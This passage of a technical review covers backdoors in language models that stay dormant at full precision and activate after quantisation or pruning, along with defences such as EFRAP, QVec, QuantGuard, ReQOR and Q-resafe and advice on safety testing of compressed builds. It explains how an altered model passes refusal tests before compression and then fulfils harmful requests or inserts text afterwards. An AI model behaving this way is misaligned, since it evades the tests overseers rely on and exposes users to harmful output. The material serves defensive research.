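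| Model | Weights | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original A | 0.34 each | 1.36 | Refuses |
| Original B | 0.29 each | 1.16 | Complies |
| Quantised copy of either | 0.30 each | 1.20 | Complies |

Original A passes a refusal test that its compressed copy fails, because all four rounding errors push the sum down. In an ordinary model such errors largely cancel, but rounding does not guarantee this.

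Pruning has a similar weakness, because originals that differ only in the deleted weights all produce the same pruned copy. A supplier can exploit either method by publishing a model that behaves well when tested before compression but misbehaves once someone compresses it.

### How large the gap can be

Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, applied three published attacks to each of four chat models with about 1.5 to 3 billion weights. They tested the altered models on 150 harmful requests from AdvBench at full precision, at 8 bits and in two 4-bit formats. One altered Qwen2.5-3B fulfilled 0% of the requests at full precision and an average of 82% once quantised. Across all the models and attacks, averages ranged from 0% to 15% before quantisation and from 78% to 92% afterwards.

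Other altered models put a brand name into ordinary replies or refused harmless requests. In one Gemma model, refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.4% to 100%. Tests of general ability would give little warning. The altered Qwen2.5-3B models scored an average of 64.4% on MMLU at full precision and 60.7% after quantisation, a loss that a user might accept as normal for a smaller model.

A quantisation-conditioned backdoor in an image classifier usually still needs a trigger in the input. The altered chat models needed only to be quantised, so a refusal test on the quantised Qwen model would have exposed the problem that the same test missed in the original. Inserted text is harder to catch because the tester would have to know what to look for. If a backdoor also needs a trigger, even the quantised model would pass an ordinary test.

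### What a signature on the original proves

Some developers sign their model files cryptographically, so that users can check who published them and that nobody has changed them since. But the signature covers only the original weights, not a quantised copy that someone else made from them. To check that a copy came from the signed weights, a user could repeat the quantisation and see whether the result matches the copy byte for byte.

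Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained suitable files. None recorded the compiler and hardware settings needed to repeat the quantisation. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the Q4_K_M files from the published information. They then worked out how the compiler combined certain arithmetic operations and, for some models, which format each part of the model used. With these details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor.

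An exact match would rule out tampering by whoever made the build. It gives no protection if the original was altered, because an honest quantisation then produces the harmful copy. Liu and Tsai say their method cannot detect such attacks.

### Defences that change the rounding

The harmful copy is only one of many quantised models close to the original. For example, a weight of 0.34 could be rounded up to 0.4 instead of down to 0.3. Several defences make such changes to break the pattern the attack depends on.

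EFRAP, from Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, learns which weights to round the "wrong" way. It writes quantisation as

Q(W) = s · (⌊W / s⌋ + R)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and R is 1 for each weight that rounds up and 0 for each that rounds down. Flipping R for the weight of 0.34 replaces an error of −0.04 with one of +0.06. For a weight of 0.31, it would replace −0.01 with +0.09. Flipping the weights with the largest errors thus reverses the strongest pushes while adding the least new error. In a preliminary test, flipping the 10% with the largest errors cut attack success almost to zero, but at 4 bits it sometimes did severe damage to accuracy.

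To limit that damage, EFRAP gives each weight an adjustable value C between 0 and 1 and minimises the following sum, one layer at a time:

Σ E · D(C, 1 − R) + Σ (Wx − Q(W)x)² + Σ (1 − 4(C − ½)²)

In the first term, E is the size of the weight's rounding error, and D is low when C is close to the flipped choice. This term therefore favours flipping most strongly where the error is largest. The second term keeps the layer's output close to the original on clean inputs x. The third term is zero only when C is 0 or 1, which forces a definite choice.

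EFRAP needs about 1% of the clean images, without labels. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success of three attacks from at least 96.7% to at most 2.8% at both 8 and 4 bits. Accuracy was also higher than in the undefended quantised models. Fine-Pruning, applied to the full-precision models while the backdoor was still dormant, left attack success between 84.9% and 100%.

QuantGuard, from *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar idea to language models. It uses adjustable rounding variables with three goals: reverse the rounding where errors are large, keep the model's output probabilities similar, and keep the weights close to their original values. It finishes before quantisation begins, so engineers can then use their normal quantisation software. FlipGuard, from the same team, is simpler and alters only the weights with the largest rounding errors.

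#### Subtracting the shift

QVec, from Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, quantises the model once to measure the shift in each weight, moves the original weights in the opposite direction, and quantises again:

δ = Q(W) − W

W′ = W − αδ

The number α controls the size of the correction. Suppose α is 0.3. The weight of 0.34 has a shift of −0.04, so QVec raises it to 0.352, which rounds to 0.4. The weight of 0.31 rises only to 0.313 and still rounds to 0.3. If the step stays the same, QVec therefore flips exactly those weights whose error exceeds

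s / (2(1 + α))

When errors are spread evenly, this share is α / (1 + α), or 23% of the weights at α = 0.3. Yang and colleagues describe δ as a direction in which quantisation adds a malicious task. With simple rounding, subtracting δ has much the same effect as flipping the weights with the largest errors, but without EFRAP's check on each layer's output.

To choose α for QVec, the defender tries several values, discards any that lower accuracy too much before or after quantisation, and picks the remaining value with the lowest attack success. Measuring attack success requires examples of the attack, which a defender who only suspects a model will not have. QVec also assumes that the defender controls the quantisation software and that it always rounds the same way.

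#### Adding random noise

The simplest defence adds Gaussian noise to every weight before quantisation, which randomly pushes some of them across a rounding boundary. In tests by Seo and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 left attack success as high as 47.6% in one case, and noise of 0.01 severely damaged general ability. Noise of 0.001 worked much better, but a defender who cannot measure attack success has no direct way to know that.

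### Defences that correct the output

Other methods accept the rounded weights as a starting point and bring the model's internal results back towards those of the original. Layer-wise activation correction, described by Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*, rests on an observation about image classifiers. Quantisation noticeably changed the activations of neurons that served the backdoor, even on clean images, and hardly changed those of other neurons. The method adjusts the weights W of each layer to minimise

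‖W₀I − Q(W)I‖²

where W₀ is the layer's original weights and I its inputs.

The change is larger on triggered images, which the defender does not have. The method therefore shifts the clean inputs slightly so that their mean and variance match the values stored in the original model's normalisation layers. Those values come from the attacker's training data, which included triggered images, so they carry some information about the trigger. This step lowered attack success only from 2.2% to 1.6% in one test, but it made results much more consistent between runs.

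On CIFAR-10, the complete method reduced attack success to between 0.6% and 1.6%, using 5% of the clean images without labels. Attack success still fell from 99.6% to 1.7% when Li and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence and trained the model so that its activations would change less. Because the correction comes after quantisation, it can follow any rounding method, whereas EFRAP replaces the rounding method.

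Li and colleagues designed both defences for classifiers, which process each image once, whereas a compressed chat model's differences from the original accumulate over a reply.

### How ReQOR repairs a chat model

ReQOR leaves the quantised weights alone and adds a small correction to the output of each layer. It has four steps.

#### Measuring each layer on the same input

The error in a quantised layer's output combines the layer's own rounding errors with those inherited from earlier layers. If f_F and f_Q are the full-precision and quantised versions of the layer, and x_F and x_Q the inputs they receive, the total difference is

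f_F(x_F) − f_Q(x_Q) = [f_F(x_Q) − f_Q(x_Q)] + [f_F(x_F) − f_F(x_Q)]

The first bracket is the layer's own contribution and the second is the difference it inherited. ReQOR isolates the layer's contribution by feeding both versions the same input, x_Q, taken from the quantised model while it is running:

c(x_Q) = f_F(x_Q) − f_Q(x_Q)

Seo and colleagues call c the same-state discrepancy. To collect examples, they had the quantised model generate up to 16 tokens in reply to each of 50 harmless prompts.

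#### Finding the main directions

ReQOR stacks these discrepancies as the rows of a matrix C and applies a singular-value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into perpendicular directions:

C = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the layer's output, and the numbers in Σ give the strength of the discrepancy along each one. Suppose a layer has two outputs and the recorded discrepancies are (3, 4), (6, 8) and (0.4, −0.3). The main direction is (0.6, 0.8), with a strength of about 11.2, and the other is (0.8, −0.6), with a strength of 0.5.

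#### Projecting onto those directions

The defender keeps the r strongest directions as the columns of a matrix B. For a new input z, ReQOR restores the part of the discrepancy that lies along them:

f*(z) = f_Q(z) + (f_F(z) − f_Q(z))BBᵀ

If r is 1 in the example and a new input has a discrepancy of (5, 5), the discrepancy's component along (0.6, 0.8) is 7. ReQOR therefore adds (4.2, 5.6) to the quantised output and leaves (0.8, −0.6) uncorrected.

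#### Storing the correction as an adapter

Used directly, that formula would need the full-precision layer at run time, which would defeat the purpose of quantisation. For a linear layer, ReQOR instead calculates a small matrix in advance:

K = (W_F − W_Q)ᵀB

f*(z) = f_Q(z) + zKBᵀ

K and B together form a low-rank adapter with r × (inputs + outputs) numbers, where r is the rank. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-32 adapter has 262,144 numbers, while the layer has about 16.8 million weights. A layer with a bias needs one more stored term. The calculation is exact and involves no training.

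The choice of directions matters far more than their number. In one altered Qwen2.5-3B, correcting the 32 strongest directions cut attack success from 76.4% to 0%, while correcting 32 random directions from the same discrepancies left it at 64.3%. The source of the inputs also matters. Seo and colleagues tested QERA, one of two earlier methods for recovering accuracy lost to quantisation that are mathematically equivalent to ReQOR under certain conditions. Using QERA to correct a single direction in an altered Gemma model left attack success at 6.7% with inputs from the original model and 0% with inputs that the quantised model had generated.

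### Suppression, lost ability, memory and knowledge

Seo and colleagues ran all the defences for language models on the same altered models. The first column of figures gives the highest attack success rate remaining across 36 combinations of model, attack and behaviour, with each rate averaged over three quantised formats. The change in MMLU is relative to the undefended quantised models. The last two columns cover a newer type of attack and whether the defender needs to measure attack success to choose the settings.

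| Defence | Highest attack success | Change in MMLU, points | Newer attack, average success | Needs attack results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 68.2% | – |
| Gaussian noise, 0.001 | 10.9% | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7% | Yes |
| QVec | 6.2% | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6% | Yes |
| FlipGuard | 33.1% | −2.9 to −0.4 | Not tested | Yes |
| QuantGuard | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4% | No |
| ReQOR, rank 32 | 11.8% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9% | No |
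| ReQOR, all directions | 11.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3% | No |

On the older attacks, no method is best on every measure. QVec has the lowest worst-case attack success but reduces the models' ability the most. QuantGuard's 63% comes from a single combination, and attack success was at most 3.8% in the other 35. Every defence in the table reduced attack success to 0% for the Qwen model where it had jumped to 82%.

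The comparison may be somewhat unfair to QVec, because Seo and colleagues fixed α at 0.3 for every model. QVec's own procedure would discard any α that lowered accuracy too much, but a smaller correction might leave more of the backdoor in place.

ReQOR is the only one of these methods that makes the deployed model larger. At rank 32, average memory rose from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB, or about 3.2%. Correcting every observed direction raised it to 4.90 GiB, losing much of the memory saved by quantisation. QuantGuard needs more at an earlier stage: gradient-based optimisation and, in these tests, 1,000 harmless examples, compared with 50 for ReQOR. All of the methods need the full-precision original, so none can help someone who has only the compressed copy.

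### Why most defences fail on the newer attack

Gaussian noise, QVec and QuantGuard barely affected the newer attack, whose success rate rose from 0% at full precision to an average of 68.2% after quantisation. The older attacks depend on where weights lie between the permitted values, whereas this one distorts the permitted values themselves. Seo and colleagues suggest that QuantGuard fails because it can only choose between values on the distorted scale, and the same limit applies to noise and QVec. ReQOR adds a separate correction to the output, so the correction does not have to match any permitted value. The test was fairly small, with eight successful combinations of model, behaviour and format.

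ReQOR has not been tested against an attacker who designs around it. It derives its directions from harmless prompts, so an attack that produced little discrepancy on such prompts might escape correction. Seo and colleagues identify this as an untested risk.

### The need for a trustworthy original

ReQOR uses the full-precision model's outputs as the standard for repair, so it depends on that model being benign. If the original fulfils harmful requests or contains an active backdoor, a perfect repair would reproduce that behaviour in the compressed copy. Layer-wise activation correction has the same limitation. Testing the original, including with detectors for ordinary backdoors, therefore remains necessary, and the repair makes the results more relevant to the compressed copy.

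Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* that the specialised defences do little against ordinary backdoors. A BadNets backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier had a success rate of 96.0% before either defence, 96.1% after EFRAP and 83.4% after layer-wise activation correction. They also list both methods as unable to handle backdoors that pruning activates.

Their own method, LMR, aims to cover all three kinds by making the attacker's category harder to reach. It first trains the classifier to get clean images wrong, which suppresses normal categories more than the attacker's, and takes the category that remains most probable as the suspect. Starting again from the original weights, it then penalises every clean image from another category by

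max(0, z_c − max_{j≠c} z_j + 3)

where z_c is the logit of the suspect category and the inner maximum is the highest logit among the others. The penalty disappears once the suspect trails by at least 3, so a trigger or a compression error has to shift the logits further to change the answer. Finally, LMR deletes the inputs to the last layer whose weights for the suspect category changed most, and briefly fine-tunes the model.

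With 1% of the clean images, LMR cut the BadNets success rate to 0.4%. Yang and colleagues report that it also worked against two quantisation-conditioned attacks at 8 bits and one pruning-conditioned attack with half the weights removed. Those tests used image classifiers with a single target category. A harmful reply from a chat model can take many forms, so LMR would need a different way to define what the model should avoid.

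## Methods that keep or restore refusal during compression

Compression can make a model refuse less often even when nobody has tampered with it, because standard quantisation and pruning methods do not count a lost refusal as an error. To keep or restore refusal, researchers have changed what quantisation optimises, kept some weights at 16 bits, retrained the quantised model, and adjusted pruning to each prompt.

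### Adding alignment to the quantisation objective

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, start from OSTQuant, a method that rotates and rescales weights and activations before rounding so that outliers do less harm. OSTQuant learns these rotations by keeping the model's output close to the original. Wee and colleagues learn them with a loss that uses two reference models, the finished chat model and the base model it came from, which has had no safety training:

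L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_quant) − α · KL(p_base ‖ p_quant)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The first term pulls the quantised model's next-token probabilities towards the chat model's, using the 500 tokens that the chat model finds most probable. The second term pushes them away from the base model's, using the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. α sets the strength of this push, and the main tests used 0.75.

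Suppose the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 80% and "Sure" 20%, while the base model gives them 10% and 90%. If quantisation moves the chat model to 60% and 40%, the loss is 0.09 − 0.75 × 0.55 ≈ −0.32. Returning to 80% and 20% lowers it to −0.86, but moving to 90% and 10% lowers it to −1.27. The loss can therefore be lower for a model that refuses more than the original did. The second term, which measures divergence from the base model, has no upper limit, although Wee and colleagues state that the full-vocabulary version with α = 1 is lowest when the quantised model matches the chat model exactly. In their tests, that version raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B to about 69,000, while limiting both terms to 500 tokens kept it at 8.43.

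The table compares the new loss with ordinary OSTQuant, with weights and activations both stored at 4 bits. Safety is accuracy on SafetyBench, and ability is average accuracy on 11 general tasks.

| Model | Safety: original | OSTQuant | New loss | Ability: original | OSTQuant | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 62.3 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
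| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 68.7 | 67.0 | 66.4 |

These safety scores are weak evidence about refusal, because Kharinaev and colleagues' Llama model scored the same on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, with and without its refusal direction. The gain on Llama-3.1-8B may also be partly due to chance, because Wee and colleagues compared five values of α on that model and benchmark, and the other four scored only 58.1 to 59.0. Their only direct test of refusal used AdvBench on Qwen2-7B, where the new loss gave the lowest attack success of the quantised versions compared. They did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

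The method took about 26 minutes to quantise Llama-2-7B on a data-centre processor, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and the quantised model is no larger or slower. The method needs the base model but no harmful prompts, because it uses 128 passages from Wikipedia as calibration data. The two reference models may differ mostly in style on such text, so the method may affect much besides safety.

### Using quantisation to recover refusals lost earlier

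Fine-tuning a chat model for a particular task can weaken its refusals before anyone compresses it. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantisation step to restore them.

They first run harmful and harmless requests through the original aligned model. For each layer, they train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds apart from the activations. They then quantise the fine-tuned model with adjustable scales and clipping limits, and choose those settings to minimise

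(1 − y) · ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² + y · λ · log(1 + exp(−(v·ĥ + c)))

Here y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, W and h are the layer's weights and activations, and Ŵ and ĥ are their quantised versions. The probe's score is v·ĥ + c, which is positive on the harmful side, and λ balances the two parts of the loss. The loss keeps the layer's output close to the fine-tuned model's for harmless requests, and pushes the activations for harmful ones further onto the harmful side, where the aligned model would refuse. Before weighting by λ, a harmful request with a score of −1 adds 1.31 to the loss, and one with a score of 3 adds 0.05.

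Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on general instructions, with malicious examples making up 10% of the data. They then applied Q-realign with 8-bit weights and activations. The harmful score is the share of AdvBench requests that drew a reply a classifier labelled harmful.

| Model | Harmful score | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.2% → 8.7% | 48.3% → 47.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% → 4.0% | 68.8% → 66.5% |
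| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% → 5.8% | 74.3% → 72.8% |

The repair is large but incomplete, since Llama-2's harmful score was zero before fine-tuning. It also works less well at lower precision. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, Llama-2's harmful score was 13.6% and its accuracy 45.4%. With both at 4 bits, the harmful score fell to 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Tan and colleagues consider that low harmful score meaningless because the model no longer wrote coherently.

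Repairing a model with 7 billion weights took about 40 minutes and 7.0 GB of memory on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Training the probes took about ten more minutes on a CPU, and the same probes work for every model fine-tuned from the same original. The repaired model is an ordinary 8-bit build, so users need no extra memory to run it.

The 150 harmful calibration requests came from a different collection than the test requests, so the method did not just memorise the test. However, all the safety results come from a subset of AdvBench, whose requests are direct and in English. Excess refusal is a particular concern because calibration used only 50 harmless requests. The probe could classify a harmless question about shooting a photo as harmful, and Tan and colleagues did not test such questions.

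### Keeping selected weights at 16 bits

Critical Weight Protection, from Al Hakim and colleagues, leaves the most important weights unrounded. It scores each weight w by

S(w) = I_safe(w) − β · I_general(w)

The quantity I is the average squared gradient of the model's error with respect to w, so it measures how sensitive the error is to that weight. The safety term uses 128 examples from AdvBench, and the general term uses 128 ordinary instructions. With β = 1, a weight with a safety sensitivity of 0.09 and a general sensitivity of 0.01 scores 0.08, while one with 0.25 and 0.30 scores −0.05. The first ranks higher despite its lower safety sensitivity because its general sensitivity is much lower. The method adds a similar score for stereotypes, keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and stores the rest at 4 bits with AWQ.

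This method uses a lot of memory. It averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, or 70% of the original size, not counting any record of which weights are stored at which precision. An ordinary 8-bit build is smaller, and LLM.int8() preserved safe replies fairly well in the same study.

These are the percentages of safe replies to harmful requests in three languages.

| Model | Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
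|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Original | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemma-7B | AWQ | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Protected | 92.5 | 54.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Protected | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AWQ | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Protected | 88.6 | 90.1 | 89.1 |

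Keeping weights at their original values should make a compressed model behave more like the original, but the protected Llama build gave more than four times as many safe replies in Korean as the original did. The original's main problem in Korean was that 58% of its replies were irrelevant or not natural sentences. At most 34% of the protected build's replies could have had that problem. Rounding the other 40% of the weights might change how often the model refuses, but it is unlikely to improve its Korean so much. It seems more likely that the two versions were run differently, and running both again in the same software would test this.

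On two English sets of harmful requests, the changes were much smaller. In Gemma, attack success on one of them, Do-Not-Answer, rose from 5.4% to 8.0% under AWQ and fell to 6.6% with protection. In Qwen, it rose from 3.2% to 3.6% and fell to 3.3%. AWQ did not raise Llama's rate, but protection still lowered it from 6.0% to 4.3%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the protected builds won about as many comparisons as the AWQ builds or slightly more. That test would detect refusals of ordinary requests, but not of harmless requests that look dangerous.

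Protecting a smaller share of the weights may be enough. With 20% of Llama's weights kept at 16 bits, an average of 6.4 bits per weight, attack success on Do-Not-Answer was 4.8%, compared with 6.1% for the original model. Accuracy on SafetyBench fell from 76.5% to 73.8%. Protecting a random 20% or 60% of the weights would show whether selecting weights by safety score matters, or whether keeping any weights at 16 bits helps.

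Chen and colleagues tried a similar approach with AWQ, keeping safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounding the others to 4. On Llama-2, with matching sampling settings, AWQ alone raised the attack success rate by 4.5 to 17.3 points, while the protected build stayed within 1.3 points of the original. On Gemma, AWQ alone raised it by 5.7 to 7.5 points and the protected build by at most 0.8. In their text, they compare a rate of 42.4% for AWQ on Llama-2 with 29.8% for the original, but according to their detailed results, these figures come from different sampling settings. If they protected 60% of the weights, their default share elsewhere, the protected build also averages 11.2 bits per weight.

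### Retraining the quantised model

The main version of Chen and colleagues' method, Q-resafe, repairs a model after quantisation:

1. Send each prompt to both the original and the quantised model.
2. Label the original's reply as preferred and the quantised model's as rejected. No person has to judge them.
3. Score each weight by |w · ∂L/∂w|, which estimates how much deleting it would change the error L on a set of prompts and replies. Treat the top 60% as safety-critical.
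4. Train only those weights to favour the preferred replies, and recalculate the scores every 1,000 steps.
5. Round the changes to the same low-precision format as the rest of the model.

The training uses direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. π₀ is the probability that the quantised model gave a reply before the repair, π the probability it gives now, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. Because the original's reply always wins, the method teaches the quantised model to imitate the original, including any harmful replies the original gives.

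The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench for 4-bit models, with QLoRA for comparison.

| Model | Data | 16 bits | QLoRA | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Harmless conversations | 0.3% (not fine-tuned) | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Ten harmful examples | 50.0% (fine-tuned) | 85.3% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Harmless conversations | 9.2% (not fine-tuned) | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-7B | Ten harmful examples | 42.3% (fine-tuned) | 61.3% | 10.4% |

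With harmless data, Q-resafe brought both models close to their originals on this benchmark. With harmful data, it prevented most of the damage, but Llama-2 was still far less safe than before. Its scores for general helpfulness were close to the original's or higher. Q-resafe's 4-bit Llama-2 took up 3.5 GB, compared with 2.8 GB for the QLoRA build and 12.6 GB for the original.

Most of the improvement seems to come from preference training. Ordinary direct preference optimisation on all the weights lowered the QLoRA model's attack success rate to 2.4%, the same as Q-resafe, but took 3.8 hours of processor time instead of 1.2. Attack success was higher when Chen and colleagues updated fewer weights, at 5.5% for the top 40% and 13.9% for the top 20%. The repair therefore needed far more than the 3% of weights whose removal had destroyed refusals in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

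Chen and colleagues took both their ten harmful examples and their test requests from AdvBench. They did not test the repaired models on harmless requests that look dangerous, so some of the improvement could come from the models refusing too readily.

### Pruning that depends on the prompt

Ordinary pruning deletes the same weights for every user. Dynamic pruning keeps the whole model in memory and skips different parts for different prompts, which saves computation but not memory. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) presents Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, which extends an earlier method called Probe Pruning.

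Both methods first run a small sample of the prompt's tokens through part of the network to see which channels are active. Probe Pruning then skips the channels with the lowest scores, calculated from their weights and activations much as in Wanda. The new method adds a check for harmful prompts. It turns the activity of the channels into a distribution p and compares this with stored distributions for harmful and harmless prompts. As Patel and colleagues describe the check, it protects extra channels when

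KL(p ‖ q_harmless) − KL(p ‖ q_harmful) ≥ τ

so that p is closer to the harmful pattern by at least a margin τ. The formula in their paper has the two terms the other way round, which would protect those channels on harmless prompts instead.

In a layer with 1,000 channels, a pruning ratio of 0.3 leaves 700. If the check detects a harmful prompt, the method first keeps the 300 channels that were most active on earlier harmful prompts, then chooses the other 400 by the usual score. It removes less than 30% of the whole model because it leaves the first six and last three layers intact.

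At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 57% of prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble them, when pruned with the refusal-preserving method. It refused 38% with Probe Pruning and 32% with random pruning. The method's refusal rate was 13% higher than Probe Pruning's in Gemma-3-12B and apparently 37% higher in Qwen2.5-14B, although the text attributes the second figure to Llama.

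Without the unpruned models' refusal rates, it is unclear how much of the loss the method recovered. A second test compared each pruned model's decisions with those of its unpruned version. At the same pruning ratio, Llama agreed with its original on 74% of prompts, compared with 62% under Probe Pruning, and Qwen on 86%, compared with 82%. This measure counts excess refusals as errors, but Patel and colleagues do not report them separately. They also report no test of general ability, so it is unknown whether the method makes ordinary answers worse.

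The stored patterns and the test prompts came from the same collection, which may make harmful prompts easier to detect than in practice. The method also assumes that channels active on harmful prompts help the model refuse, but some may only process the request's subject. Reserving 300 random channels would test that assumption.

### Testing the build that people will use

Each repair creates a new build, which needs its own safety test. The tester should run the exact file that users will get, in the same program and with the same prompt format, sampling settings and cache precision. An operator who repairs a quantised cache by giving smaller groups of channels their own step sizes should also retest the system.

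The original model and the compressed build should answer the same prompts, as in Kaya's paired comparisons, so that the test counts only changed decisions. The number of prompts determines how small a shift the test can detect. If the judge's label changes on 10% of prompts, as it did for two of Kaya's 8-bit builds, a 100-prompt test has ten changed labels. At least nine must change in the same direction for the shift to be statistically significant, so the smallest detectable shift is 8 percentage points. With 500 prompts, it is about 3 points.

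AdvBench alone is a poor test of a repaired model, because several of these methods use its requests for calibration or training. A better test adds jailbreaks, harmful requests in every language the developer supports, and harmless requests that look dangerous, such as those in XSTest. Evaluators should also count unusable replies separately from refusals and check a sample of replies by hand, including some where the judge found no change.

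A publisher testing ten builds on 500 harmful and 250 harmless prompts would collect 7,500 replies from the builds and 750 from the original model. Once recalibrated, Kadadekar's check on the wording of refusals might help the publisher decide which builds to test first.

When a developer such as DeepSeek or OpenAI releases low-precision weights from the start, the model card (the document published with the model) should state the precision, software and settings used in the safety tests. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether a refusal rate applies to the released weights or to a 16-bit version from earlier in development. Anyone who converts the released weights to another format needs to repeat the tests on the result.
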